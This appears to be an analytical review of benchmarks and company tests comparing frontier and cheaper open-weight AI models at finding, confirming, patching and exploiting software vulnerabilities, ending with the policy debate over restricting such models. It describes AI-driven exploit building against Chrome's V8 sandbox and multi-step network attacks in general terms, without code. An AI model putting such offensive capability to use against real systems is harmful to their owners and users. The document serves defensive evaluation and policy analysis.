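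GLM had 29.5 fewer findings with a call graph, but this doesn't show that the graph caused the drop. The runs with only the engineered prompt came from the larger comparison of 24 configurations, and GLM's cost about $71 each, compared with $13 to $24 for its runs with added context. GLM seems to have done much more work in the expensive runs, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the call graph. Composer's runs with only the engineered prompt also cost more than its runs with added context. Gemma's costs were similar with and without the CodeQL graph, so its gain of 4.5 findings is a fairer measure of what the graph added.

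Random variation was also large. With the CodeQL graph, GLM found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other. GPT-5.5 had its best average with the graph from Trailmark, another analysis tool, but it found 99 flaws in one run and 83 in the other. Two runs are too few to tell which kind of context is best for each model.

Smaller models can also struggle to use the tools they are given. GPT-5.5 used the tool for querying the call graph in every batch of files where it was available, while Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches in each run and often called it incorrectly. A weak model may do better when the harness puts the relevant facts directly into its instructions.

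Galea Curmi and Wilde repeated the main comparison on 21 C and C++ files with known vulnerabilities, telling the model which file to examine. With the CodeQL context, each model found only one or two more flaws: Composer went from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. The gap between Gemma and the others remained.

### Windows programs without source code

Tools may matter more when a model can't read the source code. Companies usually distribute commercial software as machine instructions, without the names and structure that make source code readable. A decompiler can reconstruct something like the original code, but often can't show which function a given instruction will call.

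*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, May 2026) presents SLYP, a harness for finding vulnerabilities. One set of tools decompiles the program and traces calls between functions. Another looks up how to contact a Windows component, and a third compiles test programs, runs them and records crashes in a debugger.

Researchers tested SLYP on 20 components of Windows services, looking for flaws that occur when two requests arrive at nearly the same time. For example, one request might release a block of memory just before another writes to it. Of the 379 functions that outside programs could call, 64 were vulnerable.

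| Model in SLYP | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed by a crash, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 7 | 5 |

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, found about two-thirds as many vulnerable functions as the frontier models. It also beat a traditional static analyser, which found at most 35, with 216 false alarms. The smaller models remained competitive at finding flaws, but Haiku fell far behind at confirming them. To confirm a flaw, a model has to write a test program, learn from its failures and try again, over a long series of steps.

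Lee and colleagues removed the specialised tools only from the frontier models, so the study does not show how much the tools helped Haiku. Without them, GPT-5.4 still found 62 vulnerable functions and Opus 4.6 found 59, but GPT-5.4 confirmed only two cases and Opus 4.6 only one. When the researchers restored just the tool for compiling and running tests, confirmed cases rose to 11 for GPT-5.4 and 14 for Opus 4.6. The tools therefore helped the strong models much more with confirming vulnerabilities than with finding them.

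The discovery scores also somewhat overstate the models' ability. They use each model's best of three runs on each component, and the list of 64 includes only flaws that the agents in the study or other researchers had already found. About one in six functions was vulnerable, which made real flaws easier to come across. Haiku wrongly flagged 7 of 315 sound functions, or about 2%. With the same accuracy in a program where only 1 function in 1,000 was flawed, about 3% of its alarms would be real, and it would struggle to confirm which ones.

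Searching a whole program is a harder test than examining 20 chosen components. When *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave agents the Windows kernel with no hint of where to look, every closed flagship model found more bugs than any open-weight one.

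## Have small models found the same vulnerabilities as frontier models?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described several old flaws the model had found in widely used software. On the same day, the security company AISLE published a test in which much smaller models detected two of those flaws, one easily and the other only rarely. AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for them, which is a large part of the work of finding a flaw. Sceptics nonetheless cited the test as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

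### AISLE's test on isolated code

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist and co-founder, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Both flaws came from free operating systems. The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD is a buffer overflow, meaning the program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is subtler. It involves comparisons between numbers that wrap round after reaching their maximum, and it can crash the system.

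Fort extracted the function containing each flaw and sent it to eight small or inexpensive models in a single message, without tools. To help them, he explained that the FreeBSD function handled data arriving from the network, and for OpenBSD he suggested considering what happens when numbers wrap round.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F, and only GPT-OSS-120b explained the flaw fully, proposing essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 explained part of it and got an A−. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classed the OpenBSD code as secure.

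Fort calls this pattern "jagged", because a model's size and price don't predict how well it will do on a particular task. A third exercise, which showed the same pattern, tested more than 25 models on a short program that seems to put a user's input into a database query but discards it first. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly classified the program as safe, while most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models wrongly flagged it as vulnerable. GPT-OSS-120b, the one model that had explained the OpenBSD flaw, made the same mistake. Fort first ran this exercise in May 2025, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 passes it.

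### Most models also flagged the corrected code

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort thought this was a fair objection and added a follow-up on 9 April, in which most of the models were given the unpatched and patched versions three times each.

They found the flaw in the original every time. On the corrected version, they gave the right answer in only 6 of 19 runs:

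| Model | Runs that correctly called the fixed code safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 |

This makes the score of eight out of eight less impressive, since a model that calls both versions vulnerable would get full marks on the first test. The models did more than guess, because they also worked out roughly how much space was left in the block of memory. But most of them would have kept reporting the flaw to a maintainer after it was fixed. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code, since the fixed code in this test looks very much like the flawed original.

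### Semgrep's test on whole files

Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, tested models on the same two flaws but gave them less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and a simple request to find it. Three were commercially available frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source. Each model made eight attempts at each flaw.

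None of the 80 answers was fully correct. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 came closest, identifying the right function and part of the cause as its main finding in two runs. Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven runs, but reported something else first. On OpenBSD, Qwen mentioned the right function in all eight runs, though only once as its main finding, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini never mentioned it.

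Semgrep's strict scoring did not count answers that mentioned the right function second. If we include them, the models named the right function in 10 of 40 runs on FreeBSD and 11 of 40 on OpenBSD. That is still a poor result, but a harness that checked every suggestion would have checked the right function in those runs.

Semgrep then gave the models only the flawed function, without AISLE's hints. All three frontier models now identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, although none gave every detail that Semgrep required for full marks. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Of the 40 answers, three covered every part of the flaw and treated the code as vulnerable, while a fourth covered every part but concluded that the code was safe.

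The amount of code and the hints given to the models changed the results of Semgrep's experiment. Small and frontier models both failed on whole files, so the experiment doesn't show that small models are worse. It is sometimes taken as evidence that these flaws require Mythos Preview, but it can't show that because Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview.

### How much guidance did each test give?

The flawed function takes up about 58 lines of a 1,653-line file in the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 7.5 million lines in roughly 35,000 files. Semgrep chose the right file for its models. AISLE also chose the right function, so its models only had to explain what was wrong with those 58 lines.

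Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes an intermediate test, in which the company chose the file but the model under test divided it into sections. A separate agent running the same model examined each section and could open other files to check its suspicions. The FreeBSD file was divided into 42 sections, one of which was the flawed function. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD flaw and the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

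| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Whole file | No full answers in 40 runs | No full answers in 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | Sections chosen by the model | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep | Flawed function | Frontier models identified it in 24 of 24 runs | Fully explained in 3 of 40 runs |
| AISLE | Flawed function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |

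The companies used different models and standards, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw when Semgrep gave it the whole file, and always found it when Vidoc split the file into sections. Nobody had told it where in the file to look. Examining each section separately may have been enough for it to find the flaw, though Vidoc's agents could also consult the rest of the code.

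GPT-5.4 had the same help and still missed the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc's models only partly reproduced two other Mythos Preview findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In the closest attempt at the wolfSSL flaw, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what the check was for. Narrowing the search can help a model examine the right code, but the model must still be able to understand a subtle flaw.

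### Can a harness supply the guidance?

AISLE replies that a good harness does this narrowing automatically, so showing a model the right function is closer to real use than it seems. Anthropic's own harness first had Claude rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then ran many attempts in parallel and filtered the results.

A week after the first test, AISLE tried to demonstrate the point with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a single program of about 1,700 lines that examines every file in a project without running any code. For each file, the scanner first asks a model to describe what the file does and where outside data enters. It then asks for a search for flaws, and in further requests has a model challenge each finding with the help of text searches of the rest of the project.

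Six models each used the scanner three times on the whole original FreeBSD file and three times on the corrected one. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original and wrongly reported it in one of 18 on the corrected file. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the corrected function every time when working alone, but never did so in the scanner. This is good evidence that a harness can make up for a small model's poor judgement, though with more missed flaws. The models had always found this one when Fort showed them the function directly.

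The result also partly answers Semgrep, because the models started with the whole file and no hint about the particular flaw. Part of the improvement over Semgrep's result may come from the scoring, because the scanner can report several flaws in a file, while Semgrep gave full marks only for a model's main finding. The scanner's instructions also focused on memory errors in C and C++, the category that includes the FreeBSD flaw.

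Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and reported hundreds of suspected flaws. He used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old and two bugs in the same part of the system as the Mythos Preview finding. The weekend's work, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost under $100 in model fees.

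That price doesn't cover the final review, and Fort doesn't identify the assistants, so a stronger model may have helped separate the real flaws from the false ones. He reports new suspected bugs in OpenBSD, but doesn't say the scanner found the old flaw that only one of his eight models explained. He also expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system found.

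Others have had some success with the approach. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both appeared to miss the known flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a more elaborate harness. A coordinating agent keeps a journal of what it has tried and decides which specialised agent should work next. A researcher used this harness with two Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce frontier models' findings and discover new zero-days.

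### HoF-Bench

Two showcase flaws are a very small sample. In July 2026, AISLE published HoF-Bench, a test built from 95 CVEs that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the Apache web server. Simecek and colleagues asked how many of these a simple scanner based on nano-analyzer could find again without a frontier model.

Ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, each examined the code behind every CVE eight times, four times with a briefing written by a model and four times without, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the reports without being told which model had written them. A report counted as a match only if it described the same code path, cause, condition for an attack and harm as the original CVE.

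The table gives each model's total over four runs, using whichever of the two conditions suited it better:

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | CVEs found, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $1.00 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.09 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | $0.75 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | $1.50 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | $0.04 | 52 |
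| Qwen 3.6 35B | Open | $0.14 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | $0.20 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | $0.30 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | $0.03 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Open | $0.15 | 38 |

All the runs together found 85 of the 95. On average, a single run found only 68% of what the same model found in four runs. Single runs also missed a lot in other tests of repeated runs.

Mixing inexpensive models cost less than running the best model repeatedly. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, or about $0.94 each, while four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128, or about $1.97 each. The difference in cost is more persuasive than the lead of five CVEs, which is small and would be less impressive if the researchers picked the three models after seeing the scores.

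Over four runs, the briefings raised the number of successful pairings of a model with a CVE from 493 to 514 out of 950, a difference that could be chance. They also increased the number of distinct reports from 1,664 to 2,088, which gave reviewers more to read, but most of the extra reports identified no additional known flaws.

The programming language made a large difference. With briefings, the median model found 81% of the CVEs in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and only 31% of those in C. The best model found only 28 of the 45 C cases, and nine of the 11 CVEs that every model missed were in C. The gap also appeared within a single type of flaw, so it isn't simply that C programs have harder types. An average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript failure to check a user's identity or permissions, compared with 3.0 for each such failure in C.

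Simecek and colleagues suggest that a JavaScript or PHP file often contains the evidence needed to recognise a flaw, while a flaw in C may depend on many earlier function calls. This matters for restriction because much widely shared software, including FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl, is written in C. Small models did best on web applications, where a flaw usually affects fewer people.

### What the 65 out of 95 leaves out

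For each CVE, the researchers gave the scanner one to seven files to examine, chosen using the known answer, with a median of 911 lines of code. This is less help than AISLE gave in April, but about as much as Semgrep gave in its whole-file test. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean a small model would find 68% of these flaws in a complete project.

AISLE's system had also already found every flaw in the test, so the test leaves out any that it couldn't find, including those that only a stronger model would notice. HoF-Bench measures how much of AISLE's record a simpler scanner can repeat. It can't measure Mythos Preview's advantage if that advantage lies in flaws that systems like AISLE's overlook. The CVEs were also all public, so some of the models may have seen descriptions of them in training.

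Nobody checked the reports that didn't match a known CVE. With briefings, the scanner produced about 4.1 distinct reports for each CVE it found. If all the unmatched reports were false, only about a quarter of the total were real, but the share could be much higher if many of them described real flaws that nobody had noticed. The 4.1 ratio comes from files with at least one known flaw, and a scan of a whole project would also produce false alarms in thousands of files with no flaws.

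No frontier model searched for the flaws. A frontier model might have found 66 or 95, so the test can't show how far behind the small models are. Adding one would be simple, since AISLE has published the data and the harness.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* has since compared Mythos directly with other models at finding one kind of flaw, where a web application fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. Mythos came 15th of 17 configurations for recall, and an open-weight model beat it on both recall and precision for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep ran Mythos through a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw, and graded its answers by a different method from the one used for the other models. The result is a reason not to assume that Mythos leads at everything, and it fits HoF-Bench's finding that small models do well on web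 applications.

### The contest over curl

The data-transfer tool curl is a better test in one way, because nobody knows the answers beforehand and its maintainers decide which reports are real. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published on 11 May, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) reported the result of a Mythos scan that someone else had arranged. Mythos listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, though he acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find.

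Many people then searched curl for flaws that Mythos had missed. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Stenberg confirmed in his weekly letter of 26 June that AISLE had reported six of them. One of the 18 had been in curl for more than 25 years.

AISLE repeated the exercise in August with a clearer baseline. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's public remark on 24 August that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list. AISLE then submitted 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs in the next release. In October, curl published 24 CVEs, 18 of which AISLE had found after improving its product over the summer. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced beforehand that the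 October release would fix a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023.

These results show that Mythos and Codex Security missed real flaws. They are weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better in general, because the comparison favours whoever searches last. Any flaw the last searcher finds is one the others missed, while the flaws the others found no longer count. Mythos had this advantage in May, when it found a flaw in code that AISLE had been scanning since the previous year. In November, a later search again found flaws that earlier ones had missed. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that a scanning service run by Anthropic, which hasn't said which model the service uses, submitted 45 supposed vulnerabilities after the October fixes. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four.

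The two sides also put in different amounts of work. The length, budget and harness of Mythos's search in May are unpublished. AISLE knew the code well, and the curl project has used AISLE's tool to check new changes since February 2026. A fair comparison would give both systems the same version of curl and the same budget, without access to each other's results.

In June, Fort also compared results on other projects in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. He counted three FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic and, in the April OpenSSL release, five for AISLE and one for Anthropic. These counts depend on how hard each company looked and how quickly it reported what it found, so they don't measure ability alone. Fort limits his claim to finding flaws and doesn't say AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits.

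### Which models did AISLE use?

AISLE hasn't said that it used small models to get the curl results, which would be strong evidence about small models if it had. In April, Fort wrote that the company had used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and got its best results with models from other sources. In June, he described the models it used as widely available or derived from open-source models. The Next Web reports that AISLE's paid audit uses the company's own specially adapted security models or the customer's existing ones.

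None of these descriptions identifies the models behind the curl findings. "Widely available" could include GPT-5.5, a frontier model that anyone could buy at the time. AISLE may have used a large model for the difficult judgements and small ones for the rest. The curl results therefore support AISLE's claim that defenders can find serious flaws without Mythos, but they don't show that a small open-weight model can find them.

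AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells a harness and argues that the harness matters more than the model. All the HoF-Bench researchers worked for AISLE or had ties to it, which they disclose. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, announced on 13 November that it had completed its purchase of AISLE. According to *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (McLauchlan, 2026), the October curl results had drawn attention to AISLE in the same week that Cohere announced the planned deal. Cohere sells AI that customers can run under their own control, so it also gains if they believe they don't need a restricted American model.

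Bruce Schneier has said that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he reportedly advises AISLE and relied on its April test, so his opinion is not independent support for the company's view. The curl maintainers also use AISLE's tool, but their decisions are more independent because they publish the flaws and fixes for anyone to inspect.

AISLE could settle much of the uncertainty by scanning the version of curl from before the October fixes with a named open-weight model and publishing every report, including the false ones. The model would need to predate the fixes so that it could not have learned about them in training.

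## What gap remains when every model has good tools?

AISLE's HoF-Bench showed that inexpensive models in a simple scanner could find many known flaws, but no frontier model used the same scanner. Suppose a small model finds 20 flaws in a program on its own and 50 in a good harness, while a frontier model finds 60 on its own and 90 in the same harness. The gap is 40 flaws with or without the harness, but it would look like 10 if only the small model were tested in the harness. Anyone who can build the harness can usually attach the stronger model to it, so the loss from a restriction would be the difference between 90 and 50.

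Better frontier models also come out while people improve their tools. In the October 2026 harness study, Composer-2.5 needed a better prompt and a call graph to match GPT-5.5, and by then GPT-6 Astra was already available.

### Twelve parts of Windows and no hints

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* introduces DeepBinary, the fullest comparison of models on equal terms. Researchers at the University of Illinois tested seven models on twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without giving them the source code. Every model had the same debugger, a virtual machine it could crash, and the same disassembler, which turns a compiled program into a more readable form. The researchers named the component and asked the model to find every bug in it, without hinting where to look.

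A bug counted only if the model's test program crashed a fresh copy of Windows and the model's explanation fitted the crash. The researchers counted reports as one bug if a single fix would resolve them. Each model had one campaign per component and could write up to three million tokens per campaign, including its reasoning. These 84 campaigns took 2,030 hours of computer time and cost about $26,000. Another 120 campaigns tested the strongest model with different tools, bringing the total to 204.

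| Model | Weights | Distinct bugs | Share of reports that were valid and new | Cost per bug | Bugs outside the three disk-image components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | 84% | $37 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | 86% | $175 | 17 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | 60% | $165 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | 79% | $11 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | 47% | $165 | 6 |
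| GLM-5.3 | Open | 13 | 50% | $386 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | 57% | $23 | 2 |

The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 bugs each, and the three closed flagships found 25 to 116. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, is also closed but found the fewest. GLM-5.3 found the most flaws in the October harness study, which used source code, but that success did not carry over to compiled programs.

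GPT-6 Sol found six times as many bugs as DeepSeek overall. Most of that lead came from three components that read disk images, which accounted for three-quarters of all the bugs in the comparison. In the other nine components, Sol found about twice as many bugs as DeepSeek.

Sol also kept finding bugs for longer. It found 51 in the first million tokens per component, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, while DeepSeek found 10, 7 and 2. But Kimi K3, another open-weight model, found eight of its 15 bugs in the third million, so not all the weaker models slowed down.

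DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug. Nine of its 19 bugs fell into the two most serious classes, compared with five of Grok's 25. At the highest standard rewards in Microsoft's bug bounty programme, DeepSeek's bugs were worth $68,000 and Grok's $57,500, and DeepSeek's campaigns cost a twentieth as much as Grok's.

But the $11 is an average, and later bugs cost more. If each million tokens cost about the same, DeepSeek's last two bugs cost about $35 each and Sol's last 43 cost about $33 each. For the price of Sol's campaigns, a defender could run DeepSeek's about 20 times. Repeated runs from scratch might find different bugs, but nobody has tested whether the total would come near 116.

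One campaign per component is enough to separate the three open-weight models from Sol, but not to rank them against each other. Sol's total varied by at most 21% of the average when the researchers repeated its campaigns. Kimi's score may be slightly too low, because ten of its 16 rejected reports failed only by exceeding a time limit when the researchers built the test programs.

Some models' training data may also have included the fixes. Excluding every bug whose fix could have been public when a model was trained would leave DeepSeek with 12 bugs and Kimi with 13. GPT-6 Sol judged the reports, including its own, and an OpenAI grant supported the work. But the crashes did not depend on Sol's verdicts, and Claude Opus 5 agreed with nearly all of those verdicts in separate checks.

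### Opening the right function was not enough

Previous tests suggested that small models do much better when someone shows them the right code. In DeepBinary, the weaker models often found the right code by themselves. Together, the seven models reported bugs in 154 functions. GLM-5.3 opened 113 of these but reported bugs in only 13, while Claude Opus 5 opened 90 and reported bugs in 52.

GLM also had trouble turning suspected bugs into crashes. It caused 76 crashes in about 12,600 experiments, while Sol caused 431 in about 13,300. A harness that only directed GLM to likely functions would often have shown it code it had already opened. One that made it examine each function separately might help more, because GLM may have opened those functions without studying them closely.

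The weaker models still found some bugs that the stronger ones missed. GLM reported one after writing about 600,000 tokens, although all six other models had opened the same function within their first 58,000. The main comparison produced 70 distinct bugs that still worked on a Windows version nine months newer, and only 16 of them were found by more than one model. A defender who used only Sol would have missed some of these bugs, and an attacker with a cheap model could have found them.

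Even together, the seven models fell far short of clearing Windows of flaws. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in these components over the nine months after the tested version, but those fixes stopped the models' test programs in only 58 cases.

### What Sol lost without its tools

The researchers then took tools away from Sol, with a smaller budget of two million tokens per component. With the standard disassembler, Ghidra, Sol found an average of 70 bugs across the twelve components. Without a disassembler it found 23, a drop of 67%. When they removed only the symbols, which give the names of functions and data, it found 44. It found 85 with one commercial disassembler and 87 with another, but most of the increase over Ghidra came from two components, so it might not hold on other software.

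Good tools therefore help the strongest model too. Even without a disassembler, Sol found more bugs than any open-weight model did with one, including when the open-weight models had the larger budget. But its lead over DeepSeek in that comparison was only four bugs, based on one set of campaigns for each model, and Sol's debugger could still show some of the program's instructions.

The test can't show how much of the gap tools close, because the researchers removed tools only from Sol. DeepSeek might have found almost nothing without a disassembler, in which case tools would have improved its results by a larger percentage than Sol's.

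### Exploit building in spring 2026

The widest gap in early 2026 was in building exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Each model received the fix and a description of the bug, so it did not have to find the bug itself. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use.

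The benchmark records how far a model gets with each bug, from causing a crash to taking full control of the V8 process. A sandbox, which limits the damage a bug can do, sits between those two points. The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each point in its three attempts.

| Model and harness | Triggered the bug | Some control inside the sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Full control | Average cost per attempt |
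|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, standard harness | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5, standard harness | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, with coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own agent software | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Kimi K2.6, standard harness | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1, standard harness | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

A better harness helped GPT-5.5 with the early steps and cut its costs by four-fifths, but led to full control in only one case. Cheng and colleagues report two cases on the benchmark's public scoreboard. The weaker models often stopped making progress before they ran out of turns, so a higher turn limit alone would probably not have closed the gap.

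Coaching did not suit every model. The harness reminded models to submit their work or keep going. With these reminders, Kimi K2.6 went from no bugs to three at the sandbox stage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total there fell from 16 to eight. Mythos Preview's cases of full control fell from 18 to 16. A fair comparison should therefore also try several harnesses and give each model the one that suits it.

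The size of the gap also depends on the target's protections. According to Cheng and colleagues, the standard version of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known bugs, switches some security protections off, whereas ExploitBench leaves the sandbox on. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 120.

### Newer models close one gap and open another

Open-weight models have since improved at building exploits, mainly through training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score but below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%). ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so these scores are not directly comparable with the counts of full control. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version of ExploitGym, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

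GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, released four months earlier, in the browser test by Fasano and colleagues. It had reached the April frontier, but on ExploitGym it was only about half as productive as the June frontier. GPT-6 Astra later solved ExploitBench completely. In the spring, no harness in Lee and Brumley's tests could give an open-weight model this ability, and people without access to Mythos Preview had to wait for a better model.

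### XBOW's tests on websites

The gap was smaller on web applications. XBOW, a company that sells automated attack tests of live websites, ran several models in its own harness. To succeed, a model had to exploit the flaw within 80 actions. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus missed 50 out of 100, Mythos Preview would miss 29. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

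When both Claude models also had the website's source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus. It was best at reading code and less impressive at proving that a suspected flaw was real. Removing access to the live site hurt results more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. This supports giving models tools to test their ideas.

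XBOW also compared the models on estimated cost. Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that giving another model more time could produce better results for less money. This finding fits DeepBinary's figures for cheap models, at least for flaws that a cheaper model can find. But XBOW profits if buyers believe a good harness matters, and its comparison did not include an open-weight model.

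### The gap at each stage

Confirmation should be measured both by the share of a model's reports that are true and by how many real flaws it confirms. Open-weight models can do very well on the first measure. Lbath and colleagues cite a harness using DeepSeek V4 Pro in which 94.5% of reports on a production program were correct. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, but many of those were in code that experts had examined for years. GLM produced few crashes in DeepBinary and Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly on Windows services, which suggests that a large gap remains on the second measure for difficult software.

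DeepSeek V4 Flash patched 80% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Linux maintainers have merged fixes from PortGPT, an agent that can run on open-weight models, but Lbath and colleagues could only infer that open-weight models patch real software without human help. It is harder to judge how well models check patches. On real software, open-weight agents have still needed a person to prepare each target or step in when they got stuck.

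A gap remains on long attacks, which combine many skills. In the joint British and American tests that NIST published, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on harder networks, but only the GPT-6 Astra models have broken into the hardest one.

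| Stage | Gap with similar tools | How much tools recover | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in a known place | Small for simple flaws, larger for subtle ones in C | Much of it, especially by reducing false alarms | Fair: many runs, but few frontier models for comparison |
| Search of a whole codebase | Small for the best low-cost models on source code, large on Windows | Nearly all for Composer-2.5, little for Gemma, unknown on Windows | Good on the size of the gap, weaker on the effect of tools |
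| Confirmation | Small in the accuracy of reports, large in confirming difficult bugs | A lot on accuracy, less on difficult bugs | Fair: the targets differ |
| Exploit building | Very large in spring 2026, smaller since GLM-5.3 | Little; better training recovered more | Good for spring, less complete for newer models |
| Patching | Small on one benchmark | Unknown | Weak: little evidence from real software |
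| Long attacks | About five months behind, with the hardest network still out of reach | Unknown | Good on the gap, but nobody varied the tools |

### Why the argument cuts both ways

The closer cheap models with tools come to a banned model, the less the ban costs excluded defenders and the less it denies attackers.

Critics of restriction therefore can't easily argue both that small models already match frontier models and that defenders will suffer badly without frontier models. Supporters have the opposite problem, because if open-weight models are so far behind that a ban would hold attackers back, it will also hold back defenders who have to use them. Either side can resolve this by showing that attackers and defenders depend on different stages of the work.

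In spring 2026, Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. This favoured restricting it. The restriction denied attackers a model that could build an exploit for a well-protected browser, which no open-weight model could yet do.

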